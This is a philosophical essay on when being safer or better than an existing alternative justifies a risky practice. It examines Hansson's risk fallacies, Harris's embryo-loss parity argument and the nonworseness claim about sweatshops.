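# When being better than an existing alternative justifies adopting a risky technology

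## How the argument from a worse alternative works

People often defend a risky technology by pointing to something worse that is already in use. The maker of a new pesticide compares it with the one farmers spray now. Operators of driverless taxis compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. A comparative argument is the inference from "this is no worse than what we have" to "we may adopt it". The reference alternative is whatever the technology is compared with, which can be a practice, a natural event or a rival product.

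Suppose a family heats its house with an old wood stove that leaks carbon monoxide. A salesman offers them a gas heater that leaks a fifth less and tells them they should buy it because it is safer than the stove. He may be right that it leaks less, but the same shop may sell an electric radiator that gives off no carbon monoxide. The family may also plan to keep using the stove in the living room and put the gas heater in a bedroom that has never had heating. The house would then hold more carbon monoxide than before, even though the new heater leaks less than the stove.

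Written out in full, his argument has three premises:

1. The reference alternative, R, causes a certain amount of harm.
2. The new technology, T, causes no more harm than R.
3. It is permissible to adopt anything that causes no more harm than R.
4. Therefore it is permissible to adopt T.

Public disputes mostly concern premise 2, because researchers can measure it. Premise 3 usually goes unstated, although the moral conclusion depends on it. The salesman could defend it by saying "you have lived with that stove for twenty years, so you evidently put up with this much risk". He could say "if you don't buy the heater, you will go on burning wood". Or he could say "you can hardly complain about a leak when you light that thing every evening". These defenses sound alike, and people switch between them in conversation, but they depend on different facts and fail in different ways.

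### What the reference alternative is for

In the remark about the twenty years, the stove serves as a measure of how much risk the family tolerates. This works only if the family accepted the stove, rather than just never getting round to replacing it, and accepted that amount of risk in itself, regardless of what came with it. The second condition is very hard to meet. In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) points out that people choose courses of action, some of which carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver who accepts the ordinary danger of a trip home may accept more danger to pass a slow car, or may reduce the danger by waiting until well after the bars close, so this behaviour doesn't reveal a single acceptable level of risk. Fischhoff cites a US Environmental Protection Agency survey of health risks and official standards,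 which found no fixed level of risk that the agency could call acceptable in all cases. He also notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses "tolerable" for risks that people accept for the time being, until a better trade-off is available. Tolerance in that sense is only weak support for adopting a new technology, because it ends once there is a better option.

"If you don't buy the heater, you will go on burning wood" is a prediction about what will happen if the family refuses. Nobody needs to have accepted R, the stove in this case, and everyone may even deplore it. The prediction supports adopting T only if R would continue without T, T would replace R rather than add to it, and nothing better is within reach. People can check these factual claims, which makes prediction the most useful of the salesman's lines and also the easiest to refute.

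The complaint about lighting the stove every evening is a parity argument, which holds that whoever accepts one practice must, to be consistent, accept a relevantly similar one. It works only against someone who accepts R, and only if T resembles R in the respects that made R acceptable to her. Treating two risks differently is not in itself inconsistent. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) calls it a myth that every sector of society should decide on safety measures by the same standard. He argues that road safety belongs with town planning, and workplace safety with labour law. Fischhoff gives a sharper example. A middle-aged worker chooses to live at the factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute, while a child lives there because her parents could not afford to move when the factory opened. Both run the same risk from the factory's emissions, but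 someone who objects only to the child's exposure is not contradicting herself.

A successful parity argument shows that accepting R while rejecting T is inconsistent, but it doesn't establish that T should be accepted, because rejecting R would also resolve the inconsistency. The family could either buy the heater or throw out the stove.

### The sheer size fallacy

The best-known criticism of comparative arguments is that tolerating one risk does not commit society to accepting a smaller one. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) named ten errors of reasoning that he found to be common in public debates about risk. The first, the sheer size fallacy, is to conclude that society should accept Y because it accepts X and Y is a smaller risk than X. His examples are telling people that they "have to" accept a chemical exposure because they are more likely to be struck by lightning than harmed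 by it, and defending a technology by comparing its risk with the chance of a falling meteorite.

Hansson's main objection is that nobody is choosing between the chemical and lightning. Banning or permitting the chemical doesn't change the amount of lightning. He holds that a comparison can guide a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives within that decision, so a pesticide should be compared with other pesticides and with ways of farming without any. The fallacy would also allow risks to accumulate. Ten chemicals, each nine-tenths as dangerous as lightning, would all pass the test individually, but together they would add nine times the danger of lightning to the danger from lightning itself.

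He adds that, strictly speaking, people accept a package of the risk, the benefits that come with it and perhaps other things. They live with some large risks because they have no choice and with others because they value what they get in return. A smaller risk from a worthless product may therefore be a worse choice than a larger risk from a useful one.

Hansson's other writings address consent and distribution. In his 2000 talk, he argued that risks are inseparable from the people who take them, run them or impose them on others. It matters whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to make a fortune. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole exceed the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all the harm to health but receive a much smaller share of the benefits. An analyst who only adds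 up totals will miss this unequal distribution. Hansson instead starts from people's right not to be put in danger by others, and asks when other considerations override it.

Hansson develops his answer in several versions. Requiring that every risk bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it would rule out driving, because a stranger driving in Stockholm endangers Hansson without benefiting him. So he lets people exchange risks, which means I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way. He then allows exchanges of different kinds of risk, so that I may live beside the factory that makes your goods while you live beside the one that makes mine. That version still permits a society in which a protected class gets nearly all the advantage and a labouring class does only marginally better than it would outside society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement.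 On his final proposal, exposing someone to a risk is justified only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Ten years earlier, Fischhoff had proposed a similar test, under which a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. Both tests are demanding. Hansson calls his a preliminary proposal and leaves "equitable" to be specified, and Fischhoff allows for compromises in practice. Even for someone who adopts neither test, they raise a problem for premise 3, which specifies an amount of harm but not who suffers it.

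A comparison with nature can still be evidence of how dangerous a technology is. Hansson (2005) recounts in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that before physicists built more powerful particle accelerators, some of them feared that the new energies might create a phase of matter that would swallow the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles of the same or higher energy already bombard the planet from space. This differs from the argument from lightning because the physicists did not infer that people who put up with cosmic rays must put up with an equal danger from a laboratory.

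A comparison can also simply help a listener grasp a small probability. In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Peter Sandman (1993) gives a checklist for people who use comparisons this way. He asks whether they are trying to clarify the size of a risk or to show up their opponents, and whether they are pre-empting the decision about acceptability. Hansson lists pre-empting that decision as the technocratic fallacy. How dangerous X is may be a scientific question, but it does not follow that scientists should decide whether X is acceptable.

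### When the two options exclude each other

A defender of comparative arguments can reply that many comparisons, unlike the one with lightning, concern a real choice. Hansson agrees that those comparisons are legitimate, and gives the example of a seat belt law. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the estimates are right, a legislature that wants fewer deaths should make belts compulsory, and nobody has to show that 300 deaths are acceptable in themselves. The legislature must choose one rule or the other, so rejecting the compulsory rule means choosing the optional one. This gives premise 3 the support it lacked when the comparison was with lightning.

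The seat-belt case is unusually clean, though. With so many accidents, chance evens out and the expected figure will be close to the real one. Hansson contrasts it with a single choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1-in-10 chance of killing one. The first option has the lower expected toll, 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but nobody can say in advance which will kill fewer, and taken on its own the case gives no compelling reason to go by the expected figure. (It may still be reasonable to do so as a policy covering many such decisions.)

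Fairness can also count against the option with less total expected harm. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can fix it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If they vent the gas, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 against ten. Hansson claims only that a rational person may still refuse to send him, because of what that would do to one individual. Readers who would send him in can accept this claim and still think the refusal mistaken.

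The argument also depends on the quality of the evidence for premise 2. An old practice has a record, while a new technology often has only estimates. Hansson says that crash statistics can show how likely an airbag is to fail, but that the old statistics no longer help if the manufacturer has changed the design significantly. He calls it "tuxedo syndrome" when people treat such decisions as bets at a roulette table with known odds, although they are more like walking into an unexplored jungle. The uncertainty can also be greater for the new option than for the old one. If someone proposed to replace the common earthworm with a genetically altered one, and had answered every specific worry, it would still be reasonable to fear effects that no one had thought of, and keeping the common earthworm carries no comparable uncertainty.

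A finding of "no difference from current practice" is also compatible with a real increase in risk. By Hansson's rule of thumb, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase only when it is about a tenth of the existing risk or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an extra death for every hundred people exposed could pass unnoticed. Hansson's list of fallacies includes the proof-seeking fallacy, which is to conclude from a lack of proof that no action is needed. Scientists have good reason to insist on strong evidence before they announce an effect, but in managing risk, believing that something highly toxic is harmless is often a worse mistake than a false alarm.

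### The options left out

Suppose that the evidence is excellent and that fairness raises no problem. An existing practice kills 100 people a year. A new technology would replace it completely and kill 80. A third option, which nobody has proposed, would kill 30. The three are otherwise equal.

The new technology is better than existing practice, and adopting it would save 20 lives a year. But choosing it over the third option would lead to 50 more deaths a year. Showing that the technology is better than existing practice doesn't show how it compares with the decision-maker's other options. Someone who wants to justify it as the best choice has to compare it with all of them, or at least with the serious ones.

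The same figures illustrate the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total probability and size of harm. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to that of a stated reference alternative. The new technology's absolute risk is 80 expected deaths a year, whatever it is compared with. Its marginal risk is minus 20 against existing practice and plus 50 against the third option. If existing practice stopped and nothing replaced it, the marginal risk of adopting the technology would be the full 80. A marginal figure is therefore meaningless without a named reference alternative. Whoever picks that alternative has considerable influence over the result, which matters when AI companies measure their models against those of competitors.

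Real comparisons have left out serious options. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of the 1970s debate over coal and nuclear power. Analysts compared the two as ways of meeting the country's need for electricity and did not consider slowing the growth of demand. Even a flawless study of which fuel killed fewer people per unit of electricity would not have corrected that omission. A 1980 report published by the NRC, the US regulator of nuclear power, concludes more generally that the controlling factor in many decisions about acceptable risk is how people define the problem, including which options and consequences they consider at all.

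A third option that is better on paper does not refute a comparative argument. It may cost far more or do the job badly, in which case other things are not equal and the whole package has to be weighed. It may also not exist yet. Hansson's delay fallacy is the inference from "if we wait we will know more" to "we should not decide now". The premise is true at every stage, so it can always be used to postpone a decision while the harm continues. The claim that "something better is coming" can be used in much the same way.

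What matters then is whether adopting T closes off the better option. Say that the third option will be ready in five years, and count deaths over ten:

| Course of action | Deaths over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep existing practice, then switch to the third option | 500 + 150 = 650 |
| Adopt the new technology now, then switch to the third option | 400 + 150 = 550 |
| Adopt the new technology now and never switch | 800 |

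Adopting now is the best of these three courses if switching to the third option later remains possible, but the worst if money already spent or rules written around the new technology prevent that switch. If adoption were permanent, waiting would be better as long as the third option arrived within about seven years.

### Replacement and addition

The saving of 20 lives assumed that the new technology fully replaces the old practice. Often it doesn't. Some people will use it who would otherwise have done nothing, like the family that puts its heater in the cold bedroom. Displacement is the extent to which use of the new technology replaces use of the reference alternative and does not merely add to it. It enters the calculation like this:

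Change in harm = (new uses × new risk per use) − (displaced old uses × old risk per use)

Suppose each use of the old practice causes one unit of harm on average. The new technology is 20 per cent safer, so each use causes 0.8 units. People use the new technology 100 times, and 60 of those uses replace a use of the old practice. The new uses cause 100 × 0.8 = 80 units of harm, while the uses they replace would have caused 60 × 1 = 60. Harm rises from 60 units to 80, even though each use of the new technology is safer than a use of the old practice.

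Dividing the formula by the number of new uses shows that total harm falls only if the share of new uses that replace old ones is larger than the ratio of the new risk per use to the old. Here that ratio is 0.8, so more than 80 of every 100 new uses would have to replace old ones.

| Safer per use by | Replacements per 100 uses needed to break even | Change in harm if 60 in 100 uses are replacements |
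|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | +20 |
| 40% | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | −10 |
| 90% | 10 | −50 |

A technology that is far safer than the old practice can reduce total harm even if it also leads to a lot of additional use, but one that is only slightly safer must replace the old practice almost one for one to do so.

A rise in total harm does not necessarily make the technology unjustified, because the 40 additional uses presumably benefited someone, for example by warming a bedroom. But those uses are justified only if their benefits outweigh the 0.8 units of harm each one causes. They should not be compared with the old practice, because the people involved would otherwise have used nothing.

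The old risk in the formula must also be the risk of the particular uses that the new technology replaces, which can be far from the average. If the 60 displaced uses were the mildest, at half a unit of harm each, they would have caused only 30 units, and total harm rises by 50. If they were the most dangerous, at two units each, they would have caused 120, and total harm falls by 40. The new technology and the average risk of the old practice, which the technology's makers would quote, are the same in both cases.

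## Embryo research compared with natural embryo loss

Embryonic stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and researchers hope to use them to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease. To obtain the cells, a researcher takes apart an embryo about five days old, which ends its development. Many people object because they believe that an embryo has the same moral status as an adult from conception. The bioethicist John Harris answered them with a parity argument that compares embryo research with the natural death of embryos in ordinary conception.

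### Harris's argument

For every live birth, wrote Harris (2003), in *Stem Cells, Sex, and Procreation*, perhaps as many as five early embryos die, almost always without anyone noticing. He had the figure of five from a personal communication, and acknowledged that the published literature made three more probable. In *Sexual Reproduction Is a Survival Lottery* (2004), he assumed five "for dramatic effect", gave each embryo a 20 per cent chance of survival, and added that nothing in his argument depended on the exact figures. (Strictly, five deaths for each birth would make the chance one in six.)

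A couple who know these facts and try for a child knowingly cause embryos to die. Hardly anyone thinks they do wrong, so people evidently judge that having a child is worth these deaths. Saving someone's life is at least as important as creating a new person. Harris concludes that anyone who accepts ordinary conception cannot object in principle to destroying embryos for research that may save lives.

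He denies that he is inferring what is permissible from what is natural. He argues that because people find the natural loss acceptable, given all the circumstances, they should accept the same result from a deliberate choice in relevantly similar circumstances. He argues similarly that because nobody regrets the birth of identical twins, copying a genome can't in itself be what is wrong with cloning.

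In *Consequentialism without Consequences*, Chan and Harris (2010) later distinguished the argument's two conclusions. The first is that embryos can't have the same moral status as persons, because the embryo loss involved in conception would then make conception unacceptable, and nearly everyone accepts it. The second is that, whatever status embryos have, if conception is acceptable, then so is research that destroys them for a comparably important purpose. Someone who accepts the first conclusion hardly needs the second, because the first removes the main objection to the research. Harris needs the second for people who still believe embryos have full moral status, whom he calls "embryo rightists".

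### Causing a death and foreseeing it

One reply is that the couple hope every embryo will live, while the researcher sets out to take one apart. This difference matters under the doctrine of double effect. As Devolder explains in *Embryo Deaths in Reproduction and Embryo Research*, the doctrine holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end may be permissible if the good is proportionate to the harm, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Chan and Harris concede that if the doctrine is sound, a person can consistently accept conception and reject embryo research, but they think it is unsound.

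Harris had argued against the doctrine of double effect by supposing that using a mobile phone within 50 metres of a pregnant woman almost always caused a miscarriage. Nobody would excuse the callers on the grounds that they only meant to talk to their friends. The example shows that people are responsible for harms they foresee, but it doesn't show that intention makes no difference. The callers act wrongly even under double effect, because a chat is not a good enough reason to cause a miscarriage. Harris answers that proportion is beside the point of the doctrine, but standard statements of the doctrine include proportion as a condition.

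In *Embryo loss and double effect*, Di Nucci argues instead that the researcher doesn't intend the deaths either. The researcher wants the cells, and would not kill an embryo that somehow survived their removal. Di Nucci accepts that the same is true of a surgeon who removes someone's vital organs to save other patients. Many readers will see the surgeon's case as a reason to distrust this test of intention.

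Even if the test is right, the surgeon has killed someone. Di Nucci sees no such difference between the couple and the researcher, because both act freely in the knowledge that embryos will die. But the couple create embryos, some of which then die of natural causes. In *Embryo Research*, Savulescu (2004) shows why this matters by imagining a world in which 80 per cent of infants die of natural causes. Having children there might well be permissible, but killing four healthy infants to save one person would not be, even though the number of deaths is the same. Savulescu supports embryo research and rejects only this argument for it.

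Harris replies with a similar case, in which five infants die after a day of life for every healthy child born. He suspects that his opponents would call it wickedly irresponsible to have children in those circumstances. Perhaps they would, but they could condemn both practices without agreeing that creating an infant who will die is as bad as killing one. For anyone who gives embryos the status of infants, Savulescu's case is the most damaging objection to the conclusion about research.

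### The embryo's own chance

Savulescu also distinguishes natural embryo loss from embryo research by who benefits from the risk. An embryo conceived naturally has the best chance of life it could have had, and its only alternative was never to exist. He compares it to a sick child who is certain to die in a remote village. Taking the child to a distant hospital is reasonable even if the journey carries an 80 per cent chance of death. Destroying an embryo for research, however, benefits only other people.

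Harris answers that many of the embryos that die naturally never had a chance either, because their genes made survival impossible. He adds that a good bet beforehand may not serve someone's interests afterwards, using an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. I might gladly have sold you my lottery ticket for a hundred pounds before the draw, but it would be unjust to force me to sell at that price once it has won a million. Similarly, conception may have been a good bet for an embryo that dies, but the death is still against its actual interests, if it has any. But the example seems to support Savulescu more than Harris. The forced sale is unjust because you take my ticket after the draw. Nobody takes anything from an embryo that fails to implant, whereas a researcher does take something from an embryo that could have lived.

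Harris's better reply is to change how the research is set up. Suppose a laboratory creates 100 embryos, picks 80 at random for research and has the other 20 implanted in willing women. Each embryo has a chance of life, and none would otherwise have existed. Savulescu and Harris agreed on a similar case in their joint paper, *The Creation Lottery* (2004). A couple will undergo in vitro fertilisation (IVF) only if two of their ten embryos go to research. All ten gain a chance of life they would not otherwise have had, so Savulescu and Harris conclude that nobody who accepts natural reproduction has reason to object.

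This meets the demand that the embryo should have a chance of benefit. But if a couple would have ten children only on condition that a laboratory may kill two of them, almost everyone would object, even though each child would get a good chance of a life it would not otherwise have had. People who give embryos the status of children can therefore also object to the bargain over embryos, because it involves killing, unlike natural reproduction. The bargain also does not justify ordinary research, in which embryos created for the purpose have no chance of being implanted.

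### Other ways to the same end

Harris's comparison also leaves out some of the available options. Savulescu grants that it may be reasonable to let four embryos die so that one person lives, if otherwise nobody would live. It doesn't follow that this is reasonable when each of the four could have had a 20 per cent chance of life.

Devolder makes the point with a city council that wants a road. Ten workers could build it in a year, but three of them would probably die. If the only alternative is no road, the council must weigh three probable deaths against the benefit of having one. But if modern machines could build the road in 16 months with no deaths, the city would get its road either way, and the council would be accepting three probable deaths only to have it four months sooner.

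Devolder applies this to IVF. A standard treatment cycle produces five to ten embryos. Doctors transfer one or two to the womb and freeze the rest, many of which eventually die. Compared with no treatment, the benefit is a child. But IVF is possible without spare embryos. Devolder cites Italy, which limited doctors to fertilising three eggs and required them to transfer every embryo. The main benefit of standard IVF over this method is that it spares women some hormone treatment and egg retrievals, which carry some risk. Devolder argues that this benefit would not justify letting embryos die if they were persons.

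IVF is therefore a better comparison for Harris's purpose than natural conception. Spare IVF embryos, like research embryos, die because of a choice that people could have made differently. Savulescu rejects the comparison with natural reproduction but thinks the comparison with IVF succeeds. But it works only against people who accept standard IVF, and many who believe that embryos have full moral status don't accept it.

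For couples who conceive naturally, the main alternative is to have no children. Harris noted that if doctors could reliably produce a child by IVF from a single embryo, his opponents would seem to have a strong obligation to stop conceiving naturally. For stem cell research, the alternative in 2003 was to use cells from adults. Harris called it an irresponsible gamble to rely on these while nobody knew whether they would work as well as embryonic cells. The case for using embryos would be weaker if adult cells proved equally effective.

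### An intermediate moral status

In *Actualizable Potential, Reproduction, and Embryo Research*, Persson and Savulescu (2010) challenged the claim that research is acceptable whatever status embryos have. They agreed with Harris that embryos matter less than babies. They argued that if having one healthy child meant also having four severely disabled babies, it would be wrong to have children that way. Since natural reproduction is not normally wrong, they concluded that embryos must have a lower status than babies.

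They then proposed that an embryo might still have some claim to protection as long as its potential is "actualizable", meaning that its biological and social surroundings will allow it to become a person. Someone who held this view could accept natural losses and still object to using such an embryo merely as material. Persson and Savulescu therefore amended Harris's conclusion, saying that producing embryos for research is permissible when producing them for reproduction is not a viable alternative.

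Chan and Harris reply that lowering the embryo's status merely repeats Harris's own conclusion and is useless against people who refuse to lower it. They also object that an embryo's status would depend on other people's plans. A laboratory technician who found an unlabelled embryo in an icebox could not tell whether it had actualizable potential without knowing whether someone meant to implant it or throw it away. If a woman with six embryos had the one child she wanted, the remaining embryos would lose their status.

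These are serious problems for actualizable potential. But to refute the claim that status doesn't matter, Persson and Savulescu needed only one coherent view on which natural loss is acceptable and research is not. A simpler view might be enough, on which embryos have a modest claim to protection that rules out killing them deliberately but doesn't rule out conceiving them when they might die. Chan and Harris could reject this view only by denying that killing an embryo is worse than knowingly creating one that will die.

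### Turning the argument round

Suppose that all these attempts to distinguish the two practices fail. The following claims would then be inconsistent:

- An embryo has the same moral status as an adult.
- It is acceptable to conceive children naturally, with the losses this now involves.
- It is wrong to destroy embryos for life-saving research.

Harris wants his opponents to give up their objection to research or their belief in full moral status. They could instead give up the claim about natural conception, just as the family in the earlier example could throw out the stove. Harris recognises this and says that embryo rightists must renounce sexual reproduction, find another justification for it, or accept the research.

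A less drastic response is to go on having children and try to reduce the losses. In *The scourge*, Ord (2008) argues that if embryos have full moral status, natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time and people must do almost everything they can to prevent it. Ord intends this as a reason to give up the belief in full status. A committed believer could instead accept the duty and campaign for research into preventing miscarriage, while still opposing research that kills embryos. This would be consistent, though very demanding. In a Public Discourse essay, a pro-life writer addresses the challenge from natural loss and maintains that respect for embryos rules out killing them for science.

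Few opponents of embryo research campaign against natural embryo loss, and Chan and Harris accuse many of them of hypocrisy. Hershenov (2020) discusses a milder explanation, that these opponents don't know their own deepest moral commitments, and offers a rival one. Even if the opponents were hypocrites, that wouldn't settle whether embryos have full moral status.

Harris considers an objection based on road deaths. Drivers know that traffic kills thousands of people a year, but we don't say that each of them accepts those deaths as justified by the benefits of driving. He replies that any one driver is very unlikely to kill someone, while a fertile couple are very likely to lose an embryo. It would be wrong for a driver to set out if he knew that he would kill somebody that day. This answers the objection well for individual drivers, but a society can also permit driving and still treat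 every road death as something to prevent, and people can take the same attitude to embryo loss in conception.

### Frequency and acceptance

Harris infers that people accept embryo loss from the fact that they go on having children. But he also says that almost all early losses go unnoticed, and a couple who have never heard of these losses can't have judged that a child is worth them. Harris holds that the loss is part of what they do whether or not they know about it. That may be true, but the parity argument depends on their having accepted it.

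Legal permission can also be weak evidence of acceptance. Harris reports that the experts who advised the British government to allow stem cell research relied mainly on its consistency with embryo research that was already legal. But existing rules may not express a consistent moral view. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* points out that they may be a compromise produced by a particular political process.

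Other writers have argued directly from the number of deaths, without asking whether anyone accepts those deaths. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* quotes a 1983 ethics committee of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which found it unconvincing to call an organism inviolable when nature is "so prodigal" with it. The paper also quotes the religion scholar Ronald Green, who drew a similar lesson from a loss rate that the paper says is wrong. Correcting the rate would not repair the inference. Like the sheer size fallacy, it treats a large existing loss as permission for more. Harris himself says natural premature death is still regrettable. If 80 per cent of infants died of natural causes, as in Savulescu's example, their parents would not conclude that infants matter little, and would want doctors to find out how to save them.

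## Sweatshop jobs and partial rescues: better than doing nothing, yet possibly wrong

A sweatshop is a workplace where people work long hours in unsafe conditions for low pay. Defenders of sweatshops, including several economists and philosophers, argue that people take these jobs because every other job open to them is worse. A company that builds no factory in a poor country does nothing for the people there, and hardly anyone blames it. So it is hard to see how a company that builds one and pays badly is doing wrong.

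This argument compares acting with a permissible refusal to act. A single employer chooses between hiring people at low pay and hiring nobody, so the comparison is closer than the one between embryo research and natural embryo loss. Hansson's objection to the comparison with lightning therefore doesn't apply here.

### The nonworseness claim

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave this defence its usual name, the nonworseness claim. As Kates (2022) states it in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, exploiting someone can't be morally worse than having nothing to do with them if the deal benefits both sides, both enter it voluntarily, and it has no bad effects on anyone else. Kates imagines two American electronics firms, Apple and Mapple. The public condemns Apple for making its products in Chinese sweatshops and praises Mapple for making its products in automated Californian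 factories, even though only Apple has done anything for poor workers in China.

The employer's argument runs as follows:

1. The employer may permissibly hire nobody.
2. Hiring people at low pay is no worse than hiring nobody.
3. Whatever is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
4. Therefore the employer may permissibly hire people at low pay.

Many critics of sweatshops deny that the workers benefit, or that people with no decent options can consent freely. If they are right about a particular factory, the nonworseness claim doesn't apply to it. Kates grants all three of the claim's conditions to see whether the moral conclusion would follow even then.

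Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, as Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*. Faraci also points out that "morally worse" can mean either that an act has worse results or that it is more seriously wrong. The employer can show that low pay has better results than no job, but she must also show that offering low pay isn't wrong, which premise 3 is supposed to establish.

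Bailey (2011), in *The Nonworseness Claim and the Moral Permissibility of Better-Than-Permissible Acts*, defines better-than-permissible acts as those that leave other people better off than some permissible alternative would. He denies that such acts are always permissible. A rescue case shows why this claim is less paradoxical than it sounds.

### A rescuer with two buttons

You are on a beach during a storm and see two swimmers in trouble. A self-steering boat with two buttons is on the sand. If you climb in and press "Both", the boat will carry you out and pick up both swimmers. If you press "One", it will pick up only one, and you will be unable to help the other. The boat is equally likely to capsize whichever button you press, and if it does, all three of you will drown. If you stay on the beach, both swimmers will die.

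Most people would say that you may stay on the beach, because you don't have to risk your life for strangers. Most would also say that pressing One is better than staying, since it will probably save somebody. But pressing One seems wrong, because you would be taking the full risk of a rescue and then leaving someone to die whom you could have saved at no extra risk.

Suppose the chance of capsizing is one in ten:

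| What you do | Expected deaths | Your risk of drowning | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the beach | 2 | None | Permissible |
| Press One | 1.2 | 10% | Wrong |
| Press Both | 0.3 | 10% | Permissible and admirable |

Pressing One is better than staying on the beach, and staying on the beach is permissible, but pressing One is still wrong. If these verdicts are right, "better than a permissible act" does not entail "permissible", and premise 3 is false. (The example needs a chance of capsizing below one half. Above that, pressing One leads to more expected deaths than staying.)

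Pressing One is wrong because the other button is there. If the boat had only a One button, pressing it would be heroic. So whether an act is permissible can depend on what other options are available, and a comparison with doing nothing leaves those options out.

*Better but Wrong* (Faraci 2025) adapts the two-button case from an example by Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler, in which you row out in a dinghy, find the swimmers side by side, and pull in only one. A defender of premise 3 could split that story into two choices: whether to row out, and then, once at sea, whether to pull in the second swimmer. By the second choice you can no longer stay ashore, so leaving him to drown isn't better than anything you could permissibly do. The two-button case blocks this reply because you choose among all three options at once.

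### Parfit's arms and Horton's children

Derek Parfit had used a similar example since 1982. In the version in *Acts and Outcomes*, you can save one of a stranger's arms by making a sacrifice that is great but smaller than losing an arm, save both arms by making the same sacrifice, or do nothing. Parfit thinks saving one arm would be admirable if it were the only way to help, but he calls it perverse when you could save both.

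Parfit nevertheless holds that acting wrongly is always worse than acting permissibly, so saving only one arm becomes a worse choice than doing nothing once saving both is possible. This is hard to accept if it means the stranger's rescuer should have stayed at home rather than save one arm. But the view doesn't help the employer. If Parfit is right, an act can leave everyone better off than a permissible alternative and still be the morally worse choice, so the benefits of the job don't establish premise 2.

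Joe Horton developed the difficulty into what he called the all or nothing problem. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one of them by holding open a small gap, but the weight will crush both your arms. You can save both by reaching a little higher and holding open a larger gap, with the same injury to you. It seems permissible to save neither and wrong to save only one. But if you ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one, then you ought to let both children die rather than save only one.

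Horton kept the added principle and gave up the claim that everyone may do nothing. According to Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Horton holds that anyone willing to lose their arms must do so to save both children. Oddly, this gives a brave person a duty that a timid person doesn't have.

Ferguson and Köhler defend the link between permissibility and goodness with a short proof, which Faraci sets out. They assume that the moral reasons for one act are at least as strong as those for another exactly when the first act is at least as good. They also assume that if an act is permissible, so is any other act with moral reasons at least as strong. In the boat case, staying on the beach is permissible and pressing One is better, so the moral reasons for pressing One are stronger and pressing One must be permissible too. Anyone who accepts both assumptions has to give up one of the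 three verdicts about the swimmers.

### Reasons to help and prerogatives to refuse

Muñoz accepts the verdicts but rejects the assumption behind the proof, which is that all of a person's options can be ranked on a single scale from worst to best, and that every option above some threshold is permissible. On that assumption, if staying on the beach is permissible, then pressing One, which ranks higher, must be permissible too.

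On his view, permissibility depends on moral reasons, which make an act better, and prerogatives, which make an act easier to justify without making it better. For example, you have a prerogative to stay on the beach because going out might kill you. You must do one act rather than another when the moral reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each swimmer's life gives you a reason of strength 10 to save them, and that your prerogative to avoid the risk has strength 1,000. The reasons for pressing Both have a total strength of 20. No reasons favor staying on the beach, but your prerogative outweighs the 20, so you may stay. Pressing One is wrong because the reasons for it have a strength of only 10, and the prerogative doesn't protect it against pressing Both, since the two buttons carry the same risk. With these numbers,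 you would have to go out if you could save more than a hundred people. Faraci likewise allows that someone might have to risk their life to save a million.

I find this the most natural account of the swimmers, but it requires that some good acts go beyond duty. Faraci thinks most people's belief in such acts may have a less flattering explanation. Perhaps morality requires the rescue, but our other reasons for staying alive outweigh that requirement. We would then be tempted to tell ourselves that staying on the beach was permissible, rather than wrong but reasonable. Faraci leaves the question open.

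### Giving up one of the verdicts

Act consequentialists can avoid the problem more simply, because they hold that an act is wrong whenever another available act would have better results. On that view, staying on the beach with odds like these was never permissible. Parfit notes that they would call both doing nothing and the partial rescue wrong, and doing nothing the worse of the two. Pressing One is then merely better than another wrong act, and premise 3 survives.

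The employer gains nothing from this, because she can no longer rely on premise 1. If she must do whatever has the best results, and a fair wage would have better results than a low one, then paying badly and hiring nobody are both wrong. Bailey argues that consequentialists have reason to reject the nonworseness claim. According to Faraci, the reason is their commitment to bringing about the most good. Faraci replies that few consequentialists today are so strict, and that most accept that some good acts are optional. Those who accept this face the same problem about the swimmers as everyone else. Bailey thinks non-consequentialists should reject the nonworseness claim too.

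A defender could instead say that pressing One is callous but permissible. This keeps the employer's argument intact, but the defender must then accept that you may leave a man to drown when you could save him without sacrificing anything.

Ferguson has suggested weakening the nonworseness claim to say only that, where mutually beneficial deals are possible, at least one of them is morally better than no deal. Hiring someone at a fair wage could then be morally better than hiring nobody, while hiring them at an unfair wage could be worse than both. Faraci objects that this overlooks how plausible it is that giving someone an unfair job does more good than leaving them in poverty without treating them unfairly.

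### Why low pay might be wrong

The swimmer case shows at most that premise 3 has exceptions, not that low pay is one of them. Saving the second swimmer requires no sacrifice from the rescuer, while a higher wage costs the employer money. If she may keep all her money by hiring nobody, perhaps she may also keep some of it by paying little. Muñoz admits that his account shows only how exploitation could be wrong without being worse than doing nothing. Something else has to explain why the employer has no prerogative to enrich herself this way.

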